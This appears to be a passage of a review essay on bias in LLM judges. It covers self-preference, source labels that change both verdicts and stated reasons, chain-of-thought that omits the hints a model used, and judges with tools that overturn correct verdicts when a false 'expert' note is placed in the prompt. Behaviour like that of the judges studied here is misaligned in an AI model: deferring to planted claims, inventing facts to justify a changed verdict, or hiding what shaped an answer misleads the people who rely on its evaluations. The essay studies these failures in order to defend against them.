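*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem of judges that can't tell good work from bad. Many studies measure self-preference by how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong or worse than its rival. These cases mostly involve questions the judge failed to solve, and a model that can't solve a question often can't grade answers to it either. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time without favouring itself.

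Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They took out the judge's wrong answer and put in another model's wrong answer to the same question, leaving the rival answer unchanged. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference:

self-preference = chance of a vote for the judge's own wrong answer − chance of a vote for another model's wrong answer

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 35.5 per cent, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent, 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons that repeated the methods of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty about the answers explained an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. The rest was concentrated in the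 larger models.

The control isn't perfect, because one wrong answer can be much more convincing than another. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Their judges were also mostly older models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o.

Newer models can still show strong self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers blind. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did on average. The mean position was about 3.43 when models ranked their own answers and 4.65 when the others ranked them, a gap of 1.22 positions.

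Random guessing can't produce that result. A judge that ranked at random would overrate its own answers if they were weak and underrate them if they were strong, and these errors would cancel out over the eight models. The result could still come from a model applying the same preferences when it writes and when it judges. For example, a model that favors medical answers listing every exception will write such answers and also rank them highly, without identifying its own. This is less of a concern for Chae and colleagues' judges, because they never saw any prose.

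Asking judges which text they wrote doesn't help much either. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models tend to claim the text they consider better, so when a judge both recognises and prefers its own answer, both responses may only reflect its opinion that the answer is better. However, recognition does seem able to influence preference. When the researchers trained three models to identify their own writing, the models generally came to prefer it more often too.

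Ansari and colleagues also repeated the ranking for 200 questions with every answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. Seeing the true names evidently did not cause the preference, and the small drop fits the weak and inconsistent effects of names in the experiments by Malacaria and Zhang and by Popov.

### Why the label effect survives this objection

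Roytburg and colleagues' objection applies to comparisons between a judge's own work and another model's. In Chae and colleagues' second experiment, the same judge scores the same set under both labels, so any uncertainty about the set's quality is the same both times. That uncertainty makes scores vary from run to run, but it should not favour one label. All ten judges gave higher average scores under the "own" label. If each had been equally likely to favour either label, the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000.

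The false labels lead to the same conclusion. A judge scored another model's set 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it the judge's own. Self-preference can't explain the increase, because the judge didn't produce the set.

A judge may still rely more on the label when it has no firm opinion of a set, which would make the effect larger. Chae and colleagues have three blind scores from each judge for every set, so they could test this by checking whether the label moved scores most where those three differed.

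## Labels that change the judge's reasons as well as its verdict

Most judges give a written reason with their verdict, and people often read the reason to decide whether to trust the verdict. That check can fail if a label has influenced both. A judge might prefer a summary because of its label and then praise it for being complete, a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalisation bias. They measured how labels affect the verdicts and reasons of five small open-weight models used as judges.

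Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained its decision in two to four sentences. In one set of comparisons, one summary came from a language model and the other from an older extractive method, which copies sentences from the document. The judges chose the language model's summary at least 970 times out of 1,000 against each of four extractive methods. Such large differences in quality could obscure the labels' effect, so Tapwal and colleagues ran most of their tests on pairs of summaries written by the same language model. Two people checked 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

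### Five versions of one comparison

The judges saw the same texts under five conditions.

| Condition | What the judge sees beside the summaries | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | The baseline, including any existing lean towards one summary |
| True label | The source of each summary | The effect of naming the sources |
| Swapped label | The two sources exchanged | Whether the preference follows the label or stays with the text |
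| Uninformative badge | A credible-looking badge that carries no information | The effect of having any mark at all |
| Swapped, then corrected | The exchanged sources, then the right ones | Whether the judge changes its verdict when the label changes |

In the same-model pairs, one of the two "true" labels was false. A language model had written both summaries, but one was labeled "LLM" (language model) and the other "TradML" (traditional method).

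The label-directed shift measures how many verdicts move towards the summary that the label favours:

label-directed shift = share of verdicts for the favoured summary with labels − the same share in the blind condition

A negative result counts as zero. Tapwal and colleagues calculate movement towards the other summary and towards a tie in the same way. The figures below are for Gemma-2-9B when prompted to judge by set criteria.

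| Verdict | Blind | With "true" labels | Change | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary labelled "LLM" is better | 9.7% | 68.0% | +58.3 points | 0.583 to the favoured side |
| Summary labelled "TradML" is better | 6.3% | 10.5% | +4.2 points | 0.042 to the other side |
| Tie | 84.0% | 21.5% | −62.5 points | 0 to a tie |

Without labels, Gemma called most of these pairs ties, as the two human checkers did. When labels were added, it changed about three quarters of those ties to a preference, nearly always for the summary labelled "LLM".

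### Same author, different labels

Tapwal and colleagues report that between 0.29 and 0.51 of the probability moved to the label's side in the plain set-up, where the judge chose a summary and explained why. When the prompt listed four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency), the shift reached 0.71. The table uses shifts recalculated from the published counts, because two of the paper's figures don't match them. Gemma's plain shift comes to 0.46 rather than the reported 0.51, and Zephyr's shift with criteria comes to 0.66 rather than 0.58.

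| Judge | Plain: shift | Plain: share of possible shift | Criteria: shift | Criteria: share of possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.46 | 100% | 0.58 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 74% | 0.55 | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 100% | 0.71 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 54% | 0.70 | 84% |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.49 | 100% | 0.66 | 77% |

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs per judge, chance would rarely produce a shift above 0.05. Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, though it is less clear which property of the labels caused the change.

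The uninformative badge moved three of the judges almost as far as the source labels did. In the plain set-up, Gemma's votes for the first summary rose from 540 to 960 out of 1,000, Mistral's from 550 to 1,000 and Zephyr's from 510 to 920, while Qwen's fell from 460 to 230. Some of the effect may therefore come from the presence of a mark rather than its meaning. The cyber-defence experiment also left this possibility open. However, Tapwal and colleagues don't print the badge's wording, and a judge could take a credible-looking badge as an endorsement.

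Swapping the labels should have shown whether the judges were following the word "LLM", but the published results conflict. In the counts, all five plain judges again moved towards the first summary, by 0.26 to 0.49. According to the paper's method, the swap makes the second summary the favoured one, so the judges moved away from the label. But another table, whose caption names the first summary as the favoured one, shows plain judges moving 0.21 to 0.25 towards the second. If the method's description and the counts are both right, the judges moved towards the first summary whenever labels were present, whichever way round the labels were. Tapwal and colleagues say that they randomised the order of the summaries, which makes a simple position effect less likely, but they do not explain the pattern.

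### Why set criteria can make a label effect worse

The shift was larger with criteria for every judge, partly because of how the shift is measured. The plain judges never declared a tie, so they split their votes about evenly in the blind condition. The favoured summary could therefore gain only the remaining half or so of the votes, and with three of the judges it gained all of them. With criteria, the judges called 71 to 84 per cent of the blind pairs ties, so a label could change far more verdicts. As a share of the possible shift, the label's effect was larger with criteria only for Qwen.

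Criteria could also add to the label's effect. If the "LLM" label leads a judge to favor a summary slightly on each of the four criteria, those slight preferences add up to a clear overall preference. *Curse of Knowledge* describes a related halo effect, in which judges tend to give similar scores on every criterion. If the label changes the fluency score, the accuracy score may change with it. Tapwal and colleagues argue that the criteria also give the judge reasons to cite for a choice the label has already influenced.

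In the cyber-defence experiment, by contrast, the false label had a smaller effect under the more detailed prompt, which specified what judges should check. "Accuracy" and "fluency" name qualities to consider but give the judge no procedure for checking them.

The judges also probably didn't reason through the criteria before they decided. The paper describes them writing notes and scores for each criterion first, but its printed prompt requires only a verdict followed by an explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have shaped that verdict.

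More reasoning can make judges harder to sway. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Thinking made the judges less susceptible to every kind of bias in the study, including bias toward majority opinion.

### Writing the evidence before choosing

Tapwal and colleagues propose a procedure called proof-before-preference, which has three steps:

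1. The judge writes notes on each summary for each criterion, and supports every note with a quoted passage. It gives no scores and no verdict. The notes are then locked, so the judge can't edit them.
2. Using only the locked notes, the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are added up to rank the summaries, and the judge justifies the result by referring to the notes.

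The next table gives each judge's results with this procedure. Its last two columns show how often the judge changed its verdict when the true labels replaced the swapped ones.

| Judge | Ties per 1,000, blind | Ties per 1,000, "true" labels | Label-directed shift | Revised after correction | Revised in the plain set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 937 | 925 | 0.005 | 22% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 924 | 920 | 0.005 | 5% | 78% |
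| Mistral-7B | 824 | 825 | 0 | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 885 | 872 | 0.010 | 18% | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 897 | 895 | 0.001 | 15% | 82% |

The labels moved at most 10 verdicts in 1,000 to the favoured side. The judges started with even more ties than they had with criteria alone, so a lack of verdicts left to move can't explain this result. The procedure was also the most robust when Tapwal and colleagues made one summary wordier or more confident in tone.

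The revision rates are harder to interpret. Gemma changed 22 per cent of its verdicts after the correction, yet its totals under the true and swapped labels differ by only a few verdicts. Changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, or asking a second time may have changed some verdicts regardless of the label. Asking the judges again with the same label would have distinguished between these explanations.

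Locking the evidence only prevents the judge from rewriting its notes to suit its later choice. In the printed prompt, the label still appears beside each summary while the judge writes those notes, so it can influence which passages the judge quotes and what it writes about them.

Scoring may also account for some of the improvement. Two nearly identical summaries will often receive the same whole-number scores, and a small label effect may not be enough to change them. Tapwal and colleagues did not test a judge that scored the summaries this way without locking its notes first, so the contribution of the lock is unknown.

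They also did not report how well the procedure detects real differences. A tie was nearly always the right answer for these pairs, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have done very well.

### The cost of locking the evidence

Tapwal and colleagues expect a modest increase in computation but did not measure it. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) measured both computation and accuracy for a similar procedure. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, were tested on 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences. In one call, the judge recorded evidence about both answers without choosing between them. In a second call, it received only that record and picked a winner.

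| | One call, evidence requested | Two calls, evidence locked |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 71.7% |
| Agreement with human preferences, GPT-5 | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| Tokens per judgement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,864 | 4,183 |

Verdicts also became less stable. The share that changed when the order of the two answers was swapped rose by 9.5 percentage points for Claude and 8.0 for GPT-5. Judges that gave evidence and a verdict in one call agreed with people about as often as judges that were not asked for evidence, so asking for evidence was not the problem. Singh suggests that the record left out details the judge needed, and that the second call could not recover them without the original answers.

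This result may not apply fully to proof-before-preference. Tapwal and colleagues tell the judge to use only its notes, but their printed prompt still contains the document and both summaries. Singh did not test labels, so nobody has yet measured the benefit and the loss of accuracy in the same experiment.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

To study the reasons separately, Tapwal and colleagues selected the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict with labels as without them, and compared the two explanations. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance between explanations x and y is:

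distance = (1 − cos(x, y)) ÷ 2

The distance runs from 0, when two embeddings point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. The average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting.

These figures are surprisingly high. A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, so the explanations' vectors would have to point in largely opposite directions even though the explanations defended the same verdict on the same summaries. The paper also measures the share of explanations that changed by more than a set threshold. Values of 0.75 to 0.81 would be more plausible for that share. Either way, the measure lacks a baseline. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's wording, so the comparison needs a prompt with an irrelevant change other than a label.

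Another measure tests whether the explanations resemble a description of the favoured label more than a description of the other label. Each explanation scores 1 if its embedding is closer to the favoured label's description, 0 if it is closer to the other's, and 0.5 if it is equally close to both. The average was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the other three. All are below 0.5, so even Mistral's explanations were more often closer to the other label's description. Tapwal and colleagues treat the scores as relative, but they don't report scores for the blind explanations, so readers can't tell whether the labels raised the scores.

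The evidence of rationalisation is stronger in the cases where the verdict did change. The summaries were the same with and without labels, so an explanation that mentions only their quality leaves out the label, which changed the verdict. The paper doesn't report how often explanations mentioned the label. In the study by Marioriyad and colleagues, GPT-4o never acknowledged a source label, even though swapping the labels changed some of its verdicts.

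A label may also need some difference between the texts to have an effect. When Tapwal and colleagues labelled two copies of the same summary differently, the judges declared a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases. A judge can usually find an advantage in one of two paraphrases, which is hard to do when the texts are identical. The paper doesn't state which set-up this test used, so the ties could instead be due to proof-before-preference.

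### Do models disclose the hints they used?

Researchers have studied the same problem outside judging by planting hints in exam questions and reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when the answer there was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

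Later models write much longer reasoning, but it still often omits hints they were given in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put a suggested answer in the prompt. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found higher rates of acknowledgement in 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In those cases, the models acknowledged the hint 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the time. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. It was 79.4 per cent for an answer key supposedly obtained without permission, 53.9 per cent for a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.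 The last two hints, which the models acknowledged least often, are also the most similar to the source labels "expert" and "your own".

These percentages also depend on the method used to decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three automatic methods gave overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent for the same responses. Some methods required the reasoning to depend on the hint, while others accepted a mere mention.

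*Lie to Me* also reports a rough keyword count in which about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did. The questions asked for one of four options, so a final answer could be too short to mention a hint. Still, a judge's final explanation may omit something that appears in its thinking, and anyone who reads only the explanation would miss it.

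Whether a model discloses what influenced its answer also depends on how the information reaches it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences and checked whether their reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model stated this decision less often when the same information came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Labels in file names or retrieved documents may go unmentioned for similar reasons.

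Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They asked models for many explanations of the same answer. When the prompt included a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for one small Gemma model, but below 50 per cent for two Llama models. The models rarely mentioned hints placed in metadata, however many explanations they wrote. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence on the answer can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

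Their objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as a fabricated account. It is less helpful to someone auditing a judge, who usually reads one explanation and needs to know whether the label mattered. Models also sometimes cite causes that did not exist. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models had to justify changing to a wrong answer after a prompt that mentioned no other people. Most cited the content of the question, but some appealed to other people's opinions or a consensus.

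A more direct way to check a stated reason is to remove the supposed cause and rerun the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of results for a short program in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after they were renamed "a" and "b". The names had worked like labels, leading the model to describe what they suggested instead of what the code did.

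Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a second model could predict the effect of such edits without running them. Three tools that read the first model's internal activity gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone.

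## A stated verdict given to a judge that can check the work itself

A judge that can only read often cannot find out whether a label is true. Brown and colleagues gave each judge the record of an agent's work and tools to check it by running code, querying databases, opening files or searching the web. The prompt also included a domain expert's verdict that the work met, or did not meet, the requirements.

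*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave good reason to expect the tools to help. It had two models judge the same work with and without tools, and measured their performance by F1, a score that falls when a judge accepts failed work or rejects successful work. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Those prompts contained no earlier verdict. Brown and colleagues' experiment includes one, but because it has no comparison group of judges without tools, it can show whether tools remove the effect of a stated verdict but not whether they reduce it.

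### A verdict that always contradicts the judge

The work came from five datasets.

| Dataset | What the agent had to do | What settles the right verdict | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | Answer research questions from the web | Human annotators | 156 |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | Sort and edit files | Checking scripts | 129 |
| AJ-Bench Postgres | Change or analyse a database | Checking scripts | About 82 |
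| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks in a command-line terminal | Checking scripts | About 112 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | Tests hidden from the agent | 500 |

Brown and colleagues say the correct verdicts all came from automatic checks. According to Shi and colleagues, however, human annotators labelled the Deep Search answers against criteria they had written themselves, so the verdicts on borderline Deep Search answers are more open to dispute.

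The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judged the work blind, then again with a stated verdict that contradicted its blind one. Each judge's verdict was the majority of three runs. A judge that had passed the work was told that the expert had found requirements unmet, and one that had failed it was told that the expert had found them all met.

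Since the only options were pass and fail, the stated verdict was false whenever the judge had been right and true whenever the judge had been wrong. A judge that followed the expert could therefore lose a correct verdict (a harmful flip) or correct a mistake (a helpful flip):

harmful flip rate = correct blind verdicts that became wrong ÷ all correct blind verdicts

helpful flip rate = wrong blind verdicts that became correct ÷ all wrong blind verdicts

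### How many correct verdicts changed

The table gives the harmful flip rates. The bottom row pools the published counts for each judge.

| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
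| SWE-bench Verified | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| All items | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

Every judge lost some correct verdicts on every dataset. Brown and colleagues summarise the loss as up to 40 per cent, which is close to Opus 4.7's overall rate, but some combinations of judge and dataset lost more. The highest rate was 77 per cent, from 36 of only 47 verdicts.

The judges' accuracy without a stated verdict was a poor guide to which of them would resist a false one. Without a stated verdict, the four judges were right between 70.5 and 76.3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 was the most accurate. If someone had stated a verdict only where it was false, Opus 4.7's accuracy would have dropped to 47.0 per cent, the lowest of the four. Sonnet 4.6's would have dropped from 74.7 to 66.8 per cent, the highest of the four.

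Sonnet 4.6 had also been the agent in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and Brown and colleagues suggest that self-preference could explain its low rates on those two datasets. On the three AJ-Bench datasets, where the work came from a variety of agents, its pooled rate was 21 per cent, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 22 per cent.

The judges also changed some correct verdicts when the prompt contained a much weaker remark, from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have fully completed the task. Averaged over the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, 11 per cent of correct verdicts changed, compared with 31 per cent after the expert's confident verdict.

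Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a judge passes a borderline item 60 per cent of the time, a second set of three blind runs would produce a majority for "fail" about 35 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues don't report how often a second blind majority differed from the first, so we can't tell how much of the 11 per cent is due to chance. Chance can't explain why the confident wording nearly tripled the rate, because it affects both versions.

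### Which words carry the effect

To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 138 records of failed work and a list of seven or nine possible kinds of error. The judge marked each kind as present or absent. The added note claimed that the record contained these errors, and the effect was the share of the unmarked errors that the judge went on to mark:

effect = (errors marked with the note − errors marked blind) ÷ (errors on the list − errors marked blind)

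If a judge marks two of seven errors blind and five with the note, the effect is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent.

| What varied | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat the record as having them | 46% |
| | Says they were flagged and should be verified | 22% |
| | Directs the judge to verify them | 24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
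| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source given | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

The largest contrast in the first group is between telling the judge that an error exists and asking it to look for the error. Both notes name the same errors, so reminding the judge what to look for can't explain the difference. Certainty had almost as large an effect.

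Attributing a claim to an automated checker or an earlier language-model judge made it less persuasive than giving no source. The comparison is imperfect because the note about the language-model judge said that it had "identified" the errors, while the other notes said that the errors had been "pre-tagged".

The effect also depended on the note's position. The strongest wording had an effect of 77 per cent in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, and 66 per cent in a user message at the end of the record. Among the agent's own messages, its effect was 43 per cent, and repeating the note 25 times there didn't increase it. A judge apparently gives less weight to a claim that appears in the material under review.

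No independent source establishes which errors each record contained. Some of the extra marks may have been correct, especially since all this work had failed, so the percentages measure how much a note changed the judge's marking rather than how much it misled the judge. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran these comparisons on only one judge.

### False failures and false passes

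To examine the direction of the stated verdict, Brown and colleagues again used pass/fail verdicts and all four judges. The table separates correct passes that became fails from correct fails that became passes.

| Dataset | Correct passes changed to fail | Correct fails changed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
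| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, it was easier to make a judge reject good work than accept bad work. This may be partly because an agent has to meet every requirement to pass. A judge therefore needs only one arguable shortcoming to fail good work, but to pass bad work it has to explain away a shortcoming it has already found.

SWE-bench Verified is the exception. Brown and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models may have seen this widely used benchmark in training, and the agent's record often includes tests that passed. A passing test is concrete evidence against a claim that the work failed. But the agent's own tests can pass while the hidden ones fail, so a passing test also gives the judge something to cite if an expert wrongly says the work succeeded. Brown and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

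This dataset supplies about half of the items, so it can hide the pattern in the totals. Without it, all four judges were more likely after a false verdict to reject good work than to accept bad work.

### What the judges did before they changed their minds

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types by comparing each judge's steps with its blind run on the same item.

In over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as before and reaches the same conclusion, but then changes its verdict to match the expert's. One agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. When Sonnet 4.6 judged the work without seeing a verdict, it confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the false verdict in its prompt, it confirmed the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then failed the work with a confidence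 of 0.7, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

Hallucination means that the judge invents a fact or a requirement to justify the change. In one case, it found nine files sorted into the right folders. It then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real check would be run on a different folder, although its own commands had shown that the agent's folder was the one being evaluated.

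Under-investigation means the judge stops at the first sign that the expert was right. One agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but instead built its own tables with 12 rows. In the blind run, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the original tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When told the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls, looked only at the small tables and gave it 95.

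Over-trust accounted for 75 per cent of Opus 4.7's harmful flips and 67 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's. The two open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly over the three types. In most of the Claude judges' harmful flips, the judge already had the evidence it needed, so better access to evidence would not have helped.

The over-trust category also includes judges that interpreted the same evidence more strictly, so it is broader than the database example suggests. In one case, an agent had listed a museum's instrument as a huqin, but the museum calls it an erhu, a type of huqin. The blind judge accepted the answer, and the judge given the false verdict rejected it because of this difference. That judge didn't knowingly give up a firm conclusion, as even the blind runs had split two to one. The share of flips in which a judge openly deferred to the expert must therefore be smaller than 67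 to 75 per cent, but Brown and colleagues don't give a separate figure.

The type of failure also depended on the question. When the judges decided whether a task had succeeded, 46 per cent of their harmful flips were over-trust and 33 per cent were hallucination. On more open-ended questions, such as how robust a program was, over-trust rose to 67 or 68 per cent. A judge can more easily justify changing its verdict on a matter of opinion without inventing a fact. The open-ended questions had no automatic check, so classifying those flips relied on other models' judgement.

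Three language models did the sorting by majority vote. As a check, three people independently classified 97 harmful flips on task success without seeing the models' answers. The human majority classified 73 per cent of them as over-trust, 18 per cent as under-investigation and 9 per cent as hallucination. The models agreed with the human majority on 74 per cent of the cases, but they classified 26 cases as hallucination, while the human majority classified only nine that way. On task success, over-trust is therefore probably more common, and hallucination less common, than the models' classification indicates.

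### More investigation, more flips

Longer investigation was not consistently associated with better resistance to a false verdict. The harmful flip rate rose with the number of turns for the two Claude judges, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6, but fell for GPT-OSS-120B (−0.27) and Qwen3-235B (−0.12). All four correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.23 means that the number of turns accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation.

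The judges chose how long to investigate, so the extra work may not have caused the extra flips. Difficult items take more turns and leave more room for doubt. A judge may also keep checking because its findings contradict the expert's verdict, as Sonnet 4.6 did when it recounted the customer records. Shi and colleagues instead varied the maximum number of turns for DeepSeek V3.2 and found that a higher limit improved its judgements, but their test included no stated verdict.

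Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder won't fix their failure. The frequency of over-trust supports this better than the correlations do. A proper test would vary the turn limit while keeping the items and the false verdict the same.

### When following the expert helps

The pooled helpful flip rates were 65 per cent for Opus 4.7, 46 per cent for Qwen3-235B, 42 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 33 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Each judge's helpful flip rate was higher than its harmful flip rate. If the judges had followed the expert regardless of the evidence, the two rates would have been about equal. Apparently, either the judges' own evidence gave them some protection against harmful flips, or they were less confident in their wrong verdicts to begin with.

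Models can also correct themselves when someone merely questions an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With up to 1,024 tokens to reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right ones, for a net gain of 5.7 points in accuracy. With 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers and had no net gain in accuracy.

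A judge can change its verdict to the correct one without a good reason. *FIGS* (2026) makes this objection to a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, because the test records whether an answer became right or wrong but not whether the model yielded to pressure or accepted a valid challenge.

Brown and colleagues examined the reasons for helpful flips in the same way as for harmful ones. In 33 per cent of helpful flips, the judge ran a decisive check it had previously skipped. In 38 per cent it reinterpreted evidence it already had, and in 29 per cent it simply adopted a verdict that happened to be right. In one example of a new check, an agent claimed a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked access to the list. The blind judge assumed the claim was true. After receiving the expert's verdict that the work was incomplete,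 the judge found an archived copy of the list, and the film was not on it.

### Four remedies

Brown and colleagues tested four ways to protect Sonnet 4.6:

- A guard instruction adds one line to the prompt, warning that any earlier review may be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- The cite-evidence checklist makes the judge derive the requirements itself and cite something it observed for each one. This resembles the notes in proof-before-preference, but without the locking.
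- A learned skill is a page of advice on checking work, distilled from the judge's past runs.
- The sufficiency gate is a second pass without tools, which overturns a "fail" if the judge cited no specific failure.

The table also applies the rates to 100 hypothetical items, assuming the judge would judge 80 correctly without seeing a verdict and the stated verdict always contradicts its answer.

| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Verdicts lost | Verdicts gained | Net |
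|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 14.4 | 6.0 | −8.4 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 6.4 | 2.6 | −3.8 |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | 12.8 | 5.8 | −7.0 |
| Cite evidence | 16% | 19% | 12.8 | 3.8 | −9.0 |

Without a remedy, the judge loses 18 per cent of 80 correct verdicts, or 14.4, and corrects 30 per cent of 20 wrong ones, or 6. The guard instruction reduces these numbers to 4 and 2.4, so the judge keeps 10.4 more correct verdicts but makes 3.6 fewer corrections. The cite-evidence checklist does more harm than good, since it prevents few harmful flips but over a third of the helpful ones. The sufficiency gate changes little in either direction, partly because it doesn't check a "pass".

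Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies which prevented the most harmful flips cost even more helpful ones. This is true in percentage points, as the guard instruction lowered the helpful rate by 18 points and the harmful rate by 13. But a judge that is usually right has many more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to correct. Lee gives a formula for this trade-off, in which a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned:

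change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

With the rates in the table, the guard instruction gives a better total than no remedy when the judge's blind accuracy is above about 58 per cent. All four judges exceeded that overall, but two fell below it on the Postgres tasks.

These figures may not apply to other uses. Brown and colleagues don't explain why the starting rates of 18 and 30 per cent differ from Sonnet 4.6's pooled rates in the main experiment, which were 11 and 33 per cent. They call the reductions optimistic because they wrote the guard instruction and the learned skill knowing that the threat was an expert's verdict. The skill includes an instruction to disregard the claim "expert already reviewed this", although the appendix describes it as naming no specific cue.

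### Why a real review would change the sum

The calculation assumes that the expert contradicts the judge on all 100 items. If the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, such an expert would be right only 20 per cent of the time. A real reviewer would usually be more accurate and would often agree with the judge.

Suppose a real reviewer is right with probability r and makes mistakes independently of the judge. A false verdict then contradicts a correct judge on 80 × (1 − r) items, and a true verdict contradicts a mistaken judge on 20 × r items. The next table applies the same flip rates to these items, with and without the guard instruction.

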